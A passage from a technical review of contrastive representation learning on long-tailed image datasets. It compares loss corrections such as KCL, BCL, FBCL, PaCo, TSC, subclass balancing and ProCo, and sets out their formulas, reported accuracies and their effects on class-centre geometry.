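and treat both weights as constants when computing the gradient. The negatives still add up to $H+T$, so for the same embeddings the total push and pull on the anchor are the same as in SupCon. Only the division of the push between head classes and other classes changes. Since head anchors also push on tail embeddings, a further run could block that part of the gradient.

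The encoder should train with the contrastive loss alone, so that no logit-adjusted classifier can compensate for a poor representation. A probe trained on balanced labels would then score the same tail classes in every condition, so differences in difficulty between classes would not affect the comparison. If the few-group score varies between runs by about 0.4 points, as it did for Jeong and colleagues, then with five runs per condition the difference between two conditions would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 1 point.

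If head negatives cause the damage, reducing their share should raise accuracy with the same five images per class, widen the angles between tail centres and make tail neighbourhoods purer. The effect should be larger at a temperature of 1 than at 0.1, because the number of negatives matters more at the higher temperature. If scarcity causes the damage, the 100-image classes should score much better even with the head share unchanged, and reducing that share should make little difference to either set. If the angles change but accuracy does not, that would mean that head negatives distort the geometry as predicted, but that this distortion does not make tail classes hard to recognise.

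## Rebalancing the loss when labels are known

When labels are known, we can count the positives, negatives and anchors from each class and correct the loss for the imbalance. Most published repairs correct only one of these counts. Repairs to the positives mainly change the weight of the anchor's own second view. For the negatives, adding class prototypes brings classes missing from the batch into the loss, and averaging by class gives every negative class equal weight. Neither change removes the extra weight head classes get from having more anchors, so the regular simplex becomes the optimum only when the loss also averages anchors by class.

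### A fixed number of positives

In SupCon, a head anchor can have hundreds of positives and a tail anchor only one. K-positive contrastive learning (KCL), which Kang and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives every anchor the same number. According to *Survey on Imbalanced Data, Representation Learning and SEP Forecasting* (2023), the limit is there to stop frequent classes from dominating training. For each anchor, the method takes the second view $j(i)$ and a random set $S_k(i)$ of $k$ other views from the same class:

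$$\ell_i^{\text{KCL}} = -\frac{1}{k+1} \sum_{p \in \{j(i)\} \cup S_k(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

KCL differs from SupCon mainly in how much weight it gives the anchor's second view. SupCon already averages over its positives, so using a random sample of them gives the same pull on average, with more noise. In the batch of 100 head, 10 medium and 2 tail views, a head anchor has 99 positives, so SupCon gives the second view about 1% of the pull. With $k = 3$, KCL gives it 25% in every class.

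The larger weight probably explains why KCL repaired much of the two-class collapse that Mildenberger and colleagues found. An encoder can satisfy SupCon on a majority class by mapping every image in the class to one point, but KCL rules this out because each image must stay closer to its own second view than to other images of the class.

KCL fails when a class can't supply $k$ other views. In a random batch of 256 images from ImageNet-LT, a 5-image class almost never supplies any. A queue of 65,536 embeddings holds 2.8 of its images on average, which is still usually too few for a $k$ above 3. KCL also leaves the negatives and the number of anchors per class as unbalanced as before.

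### A fixed share for the second view

Xuan and Zhang set the second view's weight directly and keep all the other positives. Let $z_i^+$ be the second view, $P_i$ the other same-class embeddings in the queue, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. Their decoupled loss simplifies to

$$\ell_i = -\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\, z_i \cdot z_i^+ \;-\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau\,|P_i|} \sum_{t \in P_i} z_i \cdot z_t \;+\; \log \sum_{m} \exp(z_i \cdot z_m/\tau)$$

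where $m$ runs over the second view and the whole queue. SupCon is the special case $\alpha = 1/(|P_i|+1)$, which depends on class size. KCL, averaged over its random draws, is the case $\alpha = 1/(k+1)$. At the start of training, the pull from the second view is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the pull from the other images, or 11% at the recommended $\alpha = 0.1$, for every class.

The exact value of $\alpha$ matters little as long as the labels keep most of the weight. Xuan and Zhang varied $\alpha$ on ImageNet-LT while also training with a second loss that matches small crops of an image to the corresponding regions of the whole. Accuracy was 57.7% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 56.8% at $\alpha = 0$, which removes the pull toward the second view, and 39.8% at $\alpha = 1$, which ignores the labels. SupCon with the same second loss reached 56.3%, 1.4 points below the best setting.

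The method is weakest on the smallest classes. If the queue holds only one other photograph of the anchor's class, that photograph gets 90% of the pull, compared with 50% under SupCon. The encoder may then match the photograph's background rather than the species. If the queue holds none, which happens to about 4% of anchors from a 5-image class, the second term has nothing to average. Without a queue, this is usually what happens for such classes.

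### Balanced negative sampling

Lin and Yuan (2025), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, propose a loss called balanced negative sampling. Despite the name, it equalises the number of positives. It judges each pair separately with the logistic function $\sigma$, instead of comparing all pairs in one denominator. The loss takes the anchor $q_i$, adds a set $Q_i$ of $m$ further images from its class, and compares each of them with the anchor's second view $v^+$ and $n$ images from other classes:

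$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{q \in \{q_i\} \cup Q_i} \left[ \log \sigma\Big(\frac{q \cdot v^+}{\tau}\Big) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(-\frac{q \cdot v_j^-}{\tau}\Big) \right]$$

Every anchor therefore has $m+1$ positive pairs and $n(m+1)$ negative pairs. Lin and Yuan keep $m$ small because tail classes have few images. The formula does not balance the classes among the $n$ negatives, so random sampling would still draw most of them from head classes.

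*BCE3S* (2025) argues that softmax losses amplify imbalance because they measure relative similarity. That would favour a loss that treats each pair separately, but such a loss also makes the number of negatives matter more. At $\tau = 0.1$, a negative at cosine 0.5 pushes twice as hard as one at cosine 0, compared with 148 times as hard in SupCon. A hundred head-class negatives at cosine 0 therefore push about 50 times as hard as one negative at cosine 0.5. The total push from negatives can also far exceed the pull from positives, which is impossible in SupCon.

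Lin and Yuan tested the encoder with a linear probe on CIFAR-100-LT. It scored 47.1%, 6.7 points above KCL and 2.9 above subclass-balancing contrastive learning, a method that splits head classes into clusters about as large as a tail class. Compared with subclass balancing, accuracy was 6.1 points higher on the few group and 11.5 higher on the medium group, but 8.5 lower on the many group. They didn't compare the encoder with SupCon or BCL, so the results don't separate the effect of the extra positives from that of the logistic function.

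### Learnable centres for absent classes

Changing the positives does nothing for a class that is missing from the batch. Parametric contrastive learning (PaCo), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each class a learnable vector $c_k$ that takes part in every batch. *Continuous Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Recognition* (2024) rewrites the loss, leaving out the temperature, as approximately

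$$\ell_i \approx -\log \frac{\pi_y \big( a \sum_{p \in P(i)} e^{z_i \cdot z_p} + e^{z_i \cdot c_y} \big)}{\sum_k \pi_k \big( a \sum_{m \in B_k} e^{z_i \cdot z_m} + e^{z_i \cdot c_k} \big)}$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of views from class $k$ in the batch, $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training data, and $a$ sets the weight of a view relative to a centre. A class with no views in the batch still contributes $e^{z_i \cdot c_k}$.

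The centres make every class present but do not weight the classes equally, because the factor $\pi_k$ multiplies each class's whole contribution. On ImageNet-LT, the largest class's centre has 256 times the weight of the smallest's. *Continuous Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Recognition* criticises PaCo for this imbalance, but the factor is deliberate. *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* describes it as logit adjustment applied to the centres.

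Zhu and colleagues note that PaCo's centres carry much more weight than the samples and can be seen as classifier weights. A good PaCo score may therefore reflect a good classifier more than a good contrastive loss. Another risk is that a tail centre's position is learned from very little data. Anchors from the smallest ImageNet-LT class pull their centre closer 5 times per epoch, while anchors from other classes push it away in every batch.

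### Balanced contrastive learning, step by step

BCL also makes every class present, but it then gives all classes equal weight in the denominator. For each anchor, the calculation has four steps:

1. Add a prototype $c_k$ to the views of every class, including classes with no views in the batch. Zhu and colleagues call this class-complement.
2. For each class, average $\exp(z_i \cdot z_m/\tau)$ over its views and its prototype, leaving out the anchor itself. This is class-averaging.
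3. Add the $K$ averages to get the denominator.
4. Compute the log-fraction for each positive, counting the anchor's own prototype as a positive, and average the results.

Let $|B_k|$ be the number of views of class $k$ in the batch, and $A_k$ the class average from step 2:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|+1}\Big(e^{z_i \cdot c_k/\tau} + \sum_{m \in B_k} e^{z_i \cdot z_m/\tau}\Big)$$

For the anchor's own class $y$, the sum leaves out the anchor, so the divisor is $|B_y|$. With each log-fraction written as a difference, the loss is

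$$\ell_i^{\text{BCL}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \;-\; \frac{1}{\tau\,|B_y|}\Big(z_i \cdot c_y + \sum_{p \in P(i)} z_i \cdot z_p\Big)$$

If a negative class has 100 views in the batch, each view and the class prototype get 1/101 of the class's weight. With 2 views, the views and the prototype get a third each, and if the class is absent, the prototype gets all the weight. A random batch of 256 ImageNet-LT images contains on average at most about 210 of the 1,000 classes, so at equal similarity the prototypes of absent classes supply at least about 79% of the denominator. BCL with small batches therefore mostly compares images with prototypes, and the quality of those prototypes matters a great deal.

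Zhu and colleagues compute each class's prototype by passing the classifier's weight vector for that class through a network with one hidden layer. They compared this with two alternatives on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100.

| Prototype | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average of the class's embeddings | 69.7 | 54.4 | 31.9 | 53.0 |
| Learnable vector | 68.9 | 54.0 | 34.3 | 53.3 |
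| Computed from classifier weights | 69.7 | 53.8 | 35.5 | 53.9 |

The choice has little effect on the many group but makes a 3.6-point difference for the few group. A moving average has few images to draw on for a tail class, and it quickly becomes outdated because the encoder changes a lot between one tail image and the next. Zhu and colleagues give no standard deviations, so the 1.2-point difference between the other two may be noise. Prototypes can't fully replace the samples. In 200-epoch runs, comparing each anchor with prototypes alone gave 51.0%, while BCL gave 51.9%.

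BCL also leaves the conflict between positives in place, because it keeps them all in the denominator, as SupCon does.

### Giving head negatives more weight

A quite different repair gives head classes more weight in the denominator. De Alvis, Denipitiyage and Seneviratne (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Rebalanced Contrastive Loss*, multiply each class's terms by its number of training images $n_k$:

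$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{n_y \exp(z_i \cdot z_p)}{\sum_k n_k \sum_{m \in B_k} \exp(z_i \cdot z_m)}$$

They argue from margins rather than from the balance of forces, and they leave out the temperature. A negative from class $k$ counts $n_k/n_y$ times as much as a positive, where $y$ is the anchor's class. A tail anchor must therefore be much closer to its own class than to a head class to reach a low loss. If the head class is 100 times larger than the tail class, the required difference in cosine similarity increases by 0.46 at a temperature of 0.1.

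If head negatives were the main cause of poor tail accuracy, this change should lower it further. On CIFAR-100-LT, De Alvis and colleagues report 51.1% accuracy for SupCon, 51.9% for BCL and 52.2% for SupCon with their weights. On CIFAR-10-LT, the figures are 83.5%, 84.3% and 86.0%. Their method also rescales the features of some classes according to validation accuracy, which may account for part of the gain. In five runs on CIFAR-100-LT, Jeong and colleagues found no difference, with 51.5 ± 0.40 for this method and 51.7 ± 0.45 for BCL.

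Two nearly opposite changes to the negatives thus lead to about the same accuracy. The low temperature may explain this. Once an encoder separates the training classes, distant negatives have so little weight that multiplying or dividing that weight by 100 hardly matters. Both sets of runs also include a logit-adjusted classifier, which may hide a difference between the encoders.

### Is the minimum of BCL a regular simplex?

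Zhu and colleagues state that if every batch contains all classes, BCL is lowest exactly when each class collapses to a point and the points form a regular simplex. They give the minimum as

$$|\mathcal{D}|\,\log\Big(1 + (K-1)\exp\Big(-\frac{K}{K-1}\Big)\Big)$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of training samples. Jeong and colleagues prove that the simplex is not the minimum when class sizes differ.

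The dispute comes down to the sum over anchors. With collapsed classes, BCL's total loss is

$$\sum_y w_y \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} \exp\frac{\bar z_y \cdot \bar z_k - 1}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\bar z_y$ is a class centre and $w_y$ is the number of anchors from class $y$. Class-averaging has removed the class sizes inside the logarithm, but $w_y$ remains outside. In the regular simplex, the push between two centres is proportional to $w_y + w_k$. For three classes weighted 100:1:1, that is 101 between the head centre and each tail centre but only 2 between the tail centres. The simplex can be stable only if all pairs push equally hard, so moving the tail centres closer together lowers the loss.

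A calculation at $\tau = 1$ confirms this. Every anchor in the simplex has a loss of $\log(1 + 2e^{-1.5}) = 0.369$. If the tail centres merge opposite the head centre, a head anchor's loss falls to $\log(1 + 2e^{-2}) = 0.240$ and a tail anchor's rises to $\log(2 + e^{-2}) = 0.759$.

| Arrangement at τ = 1 | Head anchors, weight 100 | Tail anchors, weight 1 each | Total | Total with equal weights |
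|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | 36.9 | 0.7 | 37.6 | 1.11 |
| Tail centres merged | 24.0 | 1.5 | 25.5 | 1.76 |

Zhu and colleagues' formula gives a minimum loss of 37.6 for 102 samples, but merging the tail centres brings the loss well below that. Their proof applies the balanced-data minimum to each anchor separately, which implies that no anchor's loss can fall below 0.369. A single head anchor's loss can go lower if the tail classes' loss rises, and with a hundred head anchors this trade reduces the total. With equal weights it doesn't, and the simplex gives the lowest loss.

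Averaging the negatives can even make the distortion slightly worse. The table shows the best angle between two tail centres under each loss. The BCL values come from minimising the total above, ignoring spread within classes and differences between batches.

| Loss | 10:1:1 at τ = 1 | 100:1:1 at τ = 1 | 100:1:1 at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 62° | 0° | 104° |
| BCL | 57° | 0° | 104° |
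| BCL with equally weighted classes | 120° | 120° | 120° |

At $\tau = 1$, the tail centres merge under BCL once the head class is about 17 times as large as each tail class, compared with about 24 times under SupCon. The threshold is lower under BCL because class-averaging stops the many positives in a head anchor's denominator from weakening its push on other classes' views, as they do in SupCon. In the batch of 112 views at equal similarity, BCL without prototypes pushes a tail view 27 times as strongly through other classes' anchors as through the view's own loss, while the two pushes are equal under SupCon.

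At $\tau = 0.1$, even with weights of 100:1:1, the total loss is 1.39 with merged tail centres and 0.00006 in the simplex. The simplex is still not the exact minimum, but the best arrangement lowers the total by only 0.00003.

SupCon and BCL also have nearly the same best arrangement at this temperature. When an anchor's own class dominates its denominator, both losses reduce to a sum over pairs of classes, each weighted by $w_y + w_k$. Averaging the negatives then changes the forces early in training but not where the centres should settle. Jeong and colleagues are right about the theorem, but the error matters much less at the temperatures researchers use than in the example at $\tau = 1$.

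### Averaging the anchors by class

Fully Balanced Contrastive Learning (FBCL), which Jeong and colleagues propose, removes the remaining weights. It averages the BCL losses of each class's anchors first and then averages the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FBCL}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{y=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|B_y|} \sum_{i \in B_y} \ell_i^{\text{BCL}}$$

In the batch of 112 views, the head class's weight falls from 89% to a third and the tail class's rises from 1.8% to a third. The push on a tail view through other anchors again equals the push through its own loss. Jeong and colleagues prove that the regular simplex is the only minimum if every batch contains all classes and the embedding has enough dimensions. The penalty on within-class spread also becomes nearly equal across classes, with a coefficient of $|B_y|/(K(|B_y|-1))$. This coefficient is largest for a class with two views, about twice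 its value for a large class.

Most batches don't contain all classes, so the loss averages over the classes that supply anchors. Prototypes serve as positives and negatives but not as anchors, so a tail class has no loss of its own in batches without its images, and averaging can't correct for that. The table shows how much of ImageNet-LT's 256-fold imbalance between anchors remains.

| Batch size | Batches containing a 5-image class | Remaining imbalance between largest and smallest class |
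|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.1% | 86 to 1 |
| 1,024 | 4.3% | 23 to 1 |
| 4,096 | 16% | 6 to 1 |

Jeong and colleagues used batches of 256 because of limited GPU memory. They suggest using tail-class prototypes as extra anchors to compensate for the small batches, but they have not tested this.

Weighting each anchor by the inverse of its class's training count, or drawing every class equally often, would remove the whole imbalance on average. Jeong and colleagues compared these options on CIFAR-100-LT over five runs.

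| Change to BCL | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 52.6 | 33.8 | 51.7 ± 0.45 |
| Anchors averaged by class in the batch (FBCL) | 66.5 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 52.1 ± 0.15 |
| Anchors weighted by inverse training count | 65.5 | 52.7 | 33.6 | 51.5 ± 0.45 |
| Classes drawn equally often | 51.3 | 56.6 | 30.2 | 46.8 ± 0.39 |

The complete corrections did worse than the partial one. Inverse-count weights make one tail anchor count 100 times as much as a head anchor, and that weight falls only on the few batches in which the tail class appears. Averaging the loss within each class in a batch of 256 limits the factor to about 12, since the largest class supplies about 12 images. Drawing classes equally often repeats the same five tail images many times and shows the encoder far fewer distinct head images. Accuracy then fell even on the few group, which is consistent with overfitting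 to the repeated images.

FBCL moves the class centres further apart than BCL does. On the same dataset, it lowered the average cosine between centres from 0.298 to 0.233, and from 0.331 to 0.230 for the few group. But a regular simplex of 100 classes has a cosine of −0.01, so neither encoder is close to it. BCL's average was almost the same, 0.294, at an imbalance factor of 10. Most of the distance from the simplex therefore has some cause other than imbalance, such as images of different classes that look alike.

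### Choosing a correction

A sensible choice starts from each class's expected number of images per batch, which is the batch size times the class's share of the training data.

1. If one class fills most of every batch, correct the positives first. Use KCL with about three positives, or the decoupled loss with $\alpha$ around 0.1. The correction is too weak if neighbourhood consistency on balanced held-out images stays near the level of random mixing. It is too strong if images of the same class stop clustering, since a very large $\alpha$ discards the labels.

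2. If many classes average less than one image per batch, add prototypes before averaging the negatives. Compute them from the classifier's weights if a classifier trains alongside, and otherwise learn them as free vectors. To check them, compare each prototype with the held-out class centres. Prototypes are misleading the encoder if those of tail classes often lie closer to another class's centre than to their own.

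3. Once every class has a prototype, average the negatives and the anchors together. Averaging the negatives alone strengthens the push from head anchors on tail views. If tail accuracy rises on training images but falls on held-out ones, the tail anchors have too much weight, and a return to ordinary BCL is worth trying. Avoid inverse-count weights when the rarest classes appear in only a small fraction of batches.

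4. Use the largest batch that fits in memory, and record how often the few-group classes supply an anchor. The batch is too small if few-group accuracy keeps rising with batch size after retuning the learning rate. A queue supplies more positives and negatives but no extra anchors, so it can't replace a larger batch for this purpose.

5. Start with a temperature of 0.07 on ImageNet-LT or 0.1 on the CIFAR benchmarks, as Jeong and colleagues do. The temperature is probably too high if tail centres lie much closer to each other than in an encoder trained on balanced data, and the classifier confuses tail classes mainly with each other. It is probably too low if the loss of tail anchors drops to almost zero early on while their nearest neighbours are images with similar colours or backgrounds from other classes.

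Most of the gains above are smaller than two points, so they are best tested by changing one setting at a time and repeating each run with several random seeds. If the tail centres move apart but held-out tail accuracy stays the same, further rebalancing is unlikely to help, and effort is better spent on getting more varied tail images.

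## Fixing class positions or supplying missing features

Reweighting changes how strongly classes push and pull, but those forces still determine the class positions, and reweighting adds no images to small classes. Some repairs fix the class positions before training. Others split head classes into smaller groups, or use estimated distributions and synthetic embeddings in place of images missing from the batch or dataset. Most of these methods rely on tail-class centres estimated from very few images. The estimated centre of a five-image class can easily be almost 20 degrees off, but there is little evidence so far that spacing the centres evenly pushes tail classes into head classes.

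### Computing targets and assigning classes to them

Targeted supervised contrastive learning (TSC), proposed by Li and colleagues, starts by computing one target point per class. The $K$ targets minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(t_i \cdot t_j/\tau)$$

with every $t_i$ on the unit sphere. This takes no images, only the number of classes and the dimension of the embedding. With at least $K-1$ dimensions, the solution is the regular simplex. With fewer, gradient descent finds an approximately even arrangement.

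The targets then stay fixed, but classes can be reassigned to different targets during training. Whenever a batch contains class $k$, TSC updates the class's running centre $c_k$ to $0.9\,c_k + 0.1\,c_k'$, where $c_k'$ is the class's centre in that batch. After each training step, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one matching, finds the assignment $\sigma$ of classes to targets that minimises the total distance $\sum_k \|t_{\sigma(k)} - c_k\|$.

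The loss adds a pull towards the assigned target to the KCL loss:

$$\ell_i^{\text{TSC}} = \ell_i^{\text{KCL}} - \lambda \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot t_{\sigma(y)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau) + \sum_{k} \exp(z_i \cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

Here $y$ is the anchor's class, and the KCL part uses the same enlarged denominator. Every class is therefore present in every batch through its target, as with the prototypes in BCL. Unlike learnable prototypes, the targets are fixed, so head anchors can't move them.

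TSC doesn't balance the anchors, so a five-image class still pulls its images towards their target only five times per epoch. The running centre of such a class also updates slowly. With random batches of 256 images from ImageNet-LT, the largest class's centre loses half of its old content after about 7 batches, but a five-image class's centre takes about 600. The matching step therefore places tail classes using outdated centres. On ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, Li and colleagues train with KCL alone for the first half of the epochs, then start assigning targets.

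### What happens to semantic similarity

In a regular simplex, all targets are equally far apart, so it makes no difference which class is assigned to which target. A perfectly trained encoder would place cats as far from dogs as from aeroplanes. Similar classes can stay close only if the embedding has too few dimensions for a simplex, so that some targets are closer together than others.

To measure this, Li and colleagues use WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. They count the steps in the tree between each class and the ten classes with the nearest centres. A lower average means that neighbouring classes are more closely related. On ImageNet-LT, they compare the matching step with a random assignment that stays fixed throughout training.

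| Training | WordNet distance | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCL, no targets | 7.31 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 29.5 | 51.5 |
| TSC, random assignment | 7.81 | 61.8 | 48.1 | 29.2 | 50.8 |
| TSC, matched during training | 7.14 | 63.5 | 49.7 | 30.4 | 52.4 |

Random targets made neighbouring classes less related and lowered accuracy below that of KCL. Even spacing therefore isn't enough to improve an encoder, and can harm it by separating classes that share features. With matching, neighbours were slightly more related than under KCL, especially in the few group, where the distance fell from 7.42 to 6.94.

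The matched targets also moved the tail centres apart. In the few group, the average distance from a centre to its ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.87 to 1.05, or from about 52 to 63 degrees. The centres of a regular simplex with 1,000 classes would be 90 degrees apart, so the learned centres are evidently still not evenly spaced. This large change in geometry again came with a small change in accuracy, 0.9 points on the few group.

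Part of this gain may overlap with the gain from balancing the positives. Giving every anchor the same number of positives raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points without targets, but by only 0.6 points with targets.

### Splitting head classes into clusters

TSC and KCL treat a head class as one unit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Subclass-balancing Contrastive Learning for Long-tailed Recognition* that this can discard useful structure. A head class such as "cat" may contain many breeds and colours, while a tail class such as "platypus" may contain only a few similar images. The SupCon loss is lowest when all cat images map to the same point, so it doesn't train the encoder to keep features that distinguish one cat from another. Some of those features, such as fur texture or ear shape, might have helped it recognize a rare animal.

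Their method splits each head class into clusters about the size of a tail class. The maximum cluster size is $M = \max(n_{\min}, \delta)$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class and $\delta$ is a lower limit that prevents tiny clusters. The clustering works as follows:

1. Choose initial cluster centres that are far apart.
2. Among all unassigned images and open clusters, find the image and centre with the highest cosine similarity, and put the image in that cluster.
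3. Close a cluster once it holds $M$ images. Repeat step 2 until every image has a cluster.
4. Recompute each centre as the mean of its cluster, then repeat the assignment for a fixed number of rounds.

With a limit of 20 images per cluster, the largest class in CIFAR-100-LT would form 25 clusters. The limit keeps cluster sizes balanced but can make clusters less coherent. If 30 of the cats are black, at least 10 of them must go into other clusters, and the last images assigned must go wherever there is room. Hou and colleagues warm up the encoder with SupCon or KCL so that the first clusters are meaningful, and recompute the clusters every few epochs.

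The loss then has two levels of positives. Let $S_i$ contain the anchor's second view and the other images in its cluster, and let $O_i$ contain the second view and the images of its class in other clusters. Then

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{p \in S_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau_1)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau_1)} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau_2)}{\sum_{a \in R_i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau_2)}$$

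where $R_i$ leaves out the anchor and the other images in its cluster. The cluster-level term treats cats in other clusters as negatives, and the class-level term treats them as positives. The loss is low when an image is closest to its own cluster, further from the rest of its class, and furthest from other classes.

The temperature $\tau_2$ is always higher than $\tau_1$, so the class as a whole can stay looser than its clusters. It is higher for classes whose images lie farther from their centre. For a class of average looseness, the formula gives $\tau_2 = e\,\tau_1$, or 0.27 if $\tau_1$ is 0.1. On CIFAR-100-LT, removing any one of the warm-up, the repeated clustering or the class-specific temperature lowered accuracy by about one point.

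Hou and colleagues also argue that KCL overuses tail images, but this argument is weaker than the one about lost structure. If a tail class has $k$ images and a head class has $100k$, a tail anchor uses a given tail image as a positive every time, while a head anchor uses a given head image only 1% of the time. But the head class also has 100 times as many anchors, so over an epoch each image serves as a positive about $k$ times in both classes.

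Subclass balancing does not split tail classes, and a tail anchor's denominator still contains the same head-class images. Accuracy on the few group of ImageNet-LT was nevertheless 1.7 points higher than with KCL. A reduction in head negatives cannot explain this gain, which plausibly comes from better features learned from head images.

Hou and colleagues also pretrained encoders and fine-tuned them to detect objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs. Their method's average precision was higher than KCL's by 0.8 points after pretraining on ImageNet-LT and by 0.7 points after pretraining on balanced ImageNet. The similar gains are further evidence that the finer positives may improve features in general rather than correct the imbalance.

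### A distribution for every class

ProCo, the probabilistic contrastive learning method of Du and colleagues, replaces the images missing from a batch with an estimated distribution. It assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is similar to a normal distribution but defined on a sphere. In $p$ dimensions, its density is

$$f(z;\mu,\kappa) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot z)}{C_p(\kappa)}, \qquad C_p(\kappa) = \int_{\|u\|=1} \exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot u)\,du$$

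The unit vector $\mu$ is the direction of the class centre, and $\kappa$ is the concentration. At $\kappa = 0$, the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, and as $\kappa$ grows, they gather around $\mu$. The constant $C_p(\kappa)$ is the integral of the numerator over the whole sphere, so dividing by it makes the total probability 1. Software can compute it from a modified Bessel function.

Both parameters come from the mean embedding $\bar z$ of the class. If $\bar R$ is the length of $\bar z$, then

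$$\mu = \frac{\bar z}{\bar R}, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{\bar R\,(p-\bar R^2)}{1-\bar R^2}$$

When the embeddings point in similar directions, their mean vector is long and the concentration is high. ProCo adds up the embeddings over a whole epoch and uses the result in the next one. A class with five images is therefore available in every batch, although its distribution is still estimated from only those five images.

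### The loss over unlimited samples

ProCo doesn't need to draw samples from these distributions. Suppose SupCon had an unlimited number of samples, with class $k$ making up a share $\pi_k$ of them. The sum over a class in the denominator would then become $\pi_k$ times the average of $\exp(z_i \cdot z/\tau)$ over its distribution. Multiplying this exponential by the density gives another exponential of the same form, because

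$$\exp(\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot z)\,\exp(z_i\cdot z/\tau) = \exp\big((\kappa_k\mu_k + z_i/\tau)\cdot z\big)$$

Its integral over the sphere is $C_p(\tilde\kappa_k)$, where $\tilde\kappa_k = \|\kappa_k\mu_k + z_i/\tau\|$. The average is therefore $E_k = C_p(\tilde\kappa_k)/C_p(\kappa_k)$, and the loss is

$$\ell_i^{\text{ProCo}} = -\log \frac{\pi_y E_y}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k E_k}$$

This is the form of SupCon that averages over positives inside the logarithm. Khosla and colleagues found that it did much worse on balanced ImageNet than averaging outside the logarithm, but it did better for ProCo on CIFAR-100-LT, at 52.8% against 52.0%. Du and colleagues chose it because it keeps the class share $\pi_y$ in the numerator and therefore includes logit adjustment.

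When classes are tightly concentrated, $E_k$ is approximately

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\mu_k\cdot z_i}{\tau} + \frac{1}{2\tau^2\kappa_k}\Big)$$

Without the second term, this is a logit-adjusted classifier whose weights are the estimated class centres. The second term gives looser classes more weight because some of their members are likely to lie near the anchor. At $\tau = 0.1$ it equals $50/\kappa_k$, so a class with $\kappa = 500$ gets about 10% more weight.

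ProCo's expected loss solves the problem of absent classes. It also stops head anchors from pushing on tail embeddings, because the stored statistics come from the previous epoch and only the anchor receives a gradient. But it doesn't weight classes equally. The largest ImageNet-LT class still has 256 times the weight of the smallest and supplies 256 times as many anchors, so the formula doesn't quite support Du and colleagues' claim that the loss naturally alleviates the long-tail problem because all classes are equivalent in it.

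On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy was 52.0% when each class was represented by a centroid, 52.1% with normal distributions and 52.8% with ProCo's distributions. The 0.8-point gain over centroids was reported without standard deviations. When Du and colleagues trained the contrastive branch alone, a small batch limited SupCon and BCL much more than ProCo, as expected if ProCo supplies the classes missing from the batch.

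### How wrong a centre from five images can be

Because of the distribution gap, Yi and colleagues object to repairs that only move class centres. Suppose the rare bird, which is perching in all five training photographs, looks like a common gull when it flies. The centre of the training images then lies further from the gulls than the true class centre does. Moving the training centre to an evenly spaced position can separate the training images from other classes but leave the true class overlapping with the gulls.

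They illustrate the objection with a drawing rather than a measurement, but a simple calculation gives a sense of scale. If a class has within-class spread $V$, the mean of $n$ independent embeddings has an error with total variance $V/n$. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of that error is perpendicular to the true centre, which has length $\sqrt{1-V}$. The estimated direction is therefore off by an angle of about

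$$\arctan\sqrt{\frac{V}{n(1-V)}}$$

For the few-shot group of ImageNet-LT, Jeong and colleagues measured a spread of about 0.36 under SupCon. The table uses this value with 128 dimensions and shows how much ProCo's formula would overestimate the concentration, because a small sample of embeddings always looks more tightly clustered around its own mean than the class really is.

| Images in the class | Typical error of the centre | Overestimate of κ |
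|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28° | 126% |
| 5 | 19° | 32% |
| 20 | 10° | 7% |
| 100 | 4° | 1% |
| 500 | 2° | 0.3% |

These error estimates are calculated as if the training images were a random sample and the encoder represented them the same way as unseen images. Both assumptions are optimistic for a tail class, so the real errors are probably larger.

A 19-degree error matters less if its direction is random. Spread over 127 perpendicular directions, it moves the centre by less than 2 degrees towards any particular head class. The drawing by Yi and colleagues can't show this because it has only two dimensions. But real images of a class vary mostly in a few ways, such as pose and background, and some of these may make the class look like another. If all the variation lay in four directions, the typical error along each would be about 9 degrees. The objection is therefore most serious when the missing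 images differ from the available ones in ways that make them resemble a head class.

### Allowing for an uncertain centre

An earlier method builds this uncertainty into the loss. Samuel and Chechik (2021), in *Distributional Robustness Loss for Long-tail Learning*, assume that the true centre lies within a radius $\varepsilon_c$ of the estimated centre $\hat\mu_c$, and they minimise an upper bound on the loss over that region. For a sample $z$ of class $c$, the bound is

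$$-\log \frac{e^{-d(\hat\mu_c,z)-2\varepsilon_c}}{\sum_{z' \in c} e^{-d(\hat\mu_c,z')-2\varepsilon_c} + \sum_{z' \notin c} e^{-d(\hat\mu_c,z')}}$$

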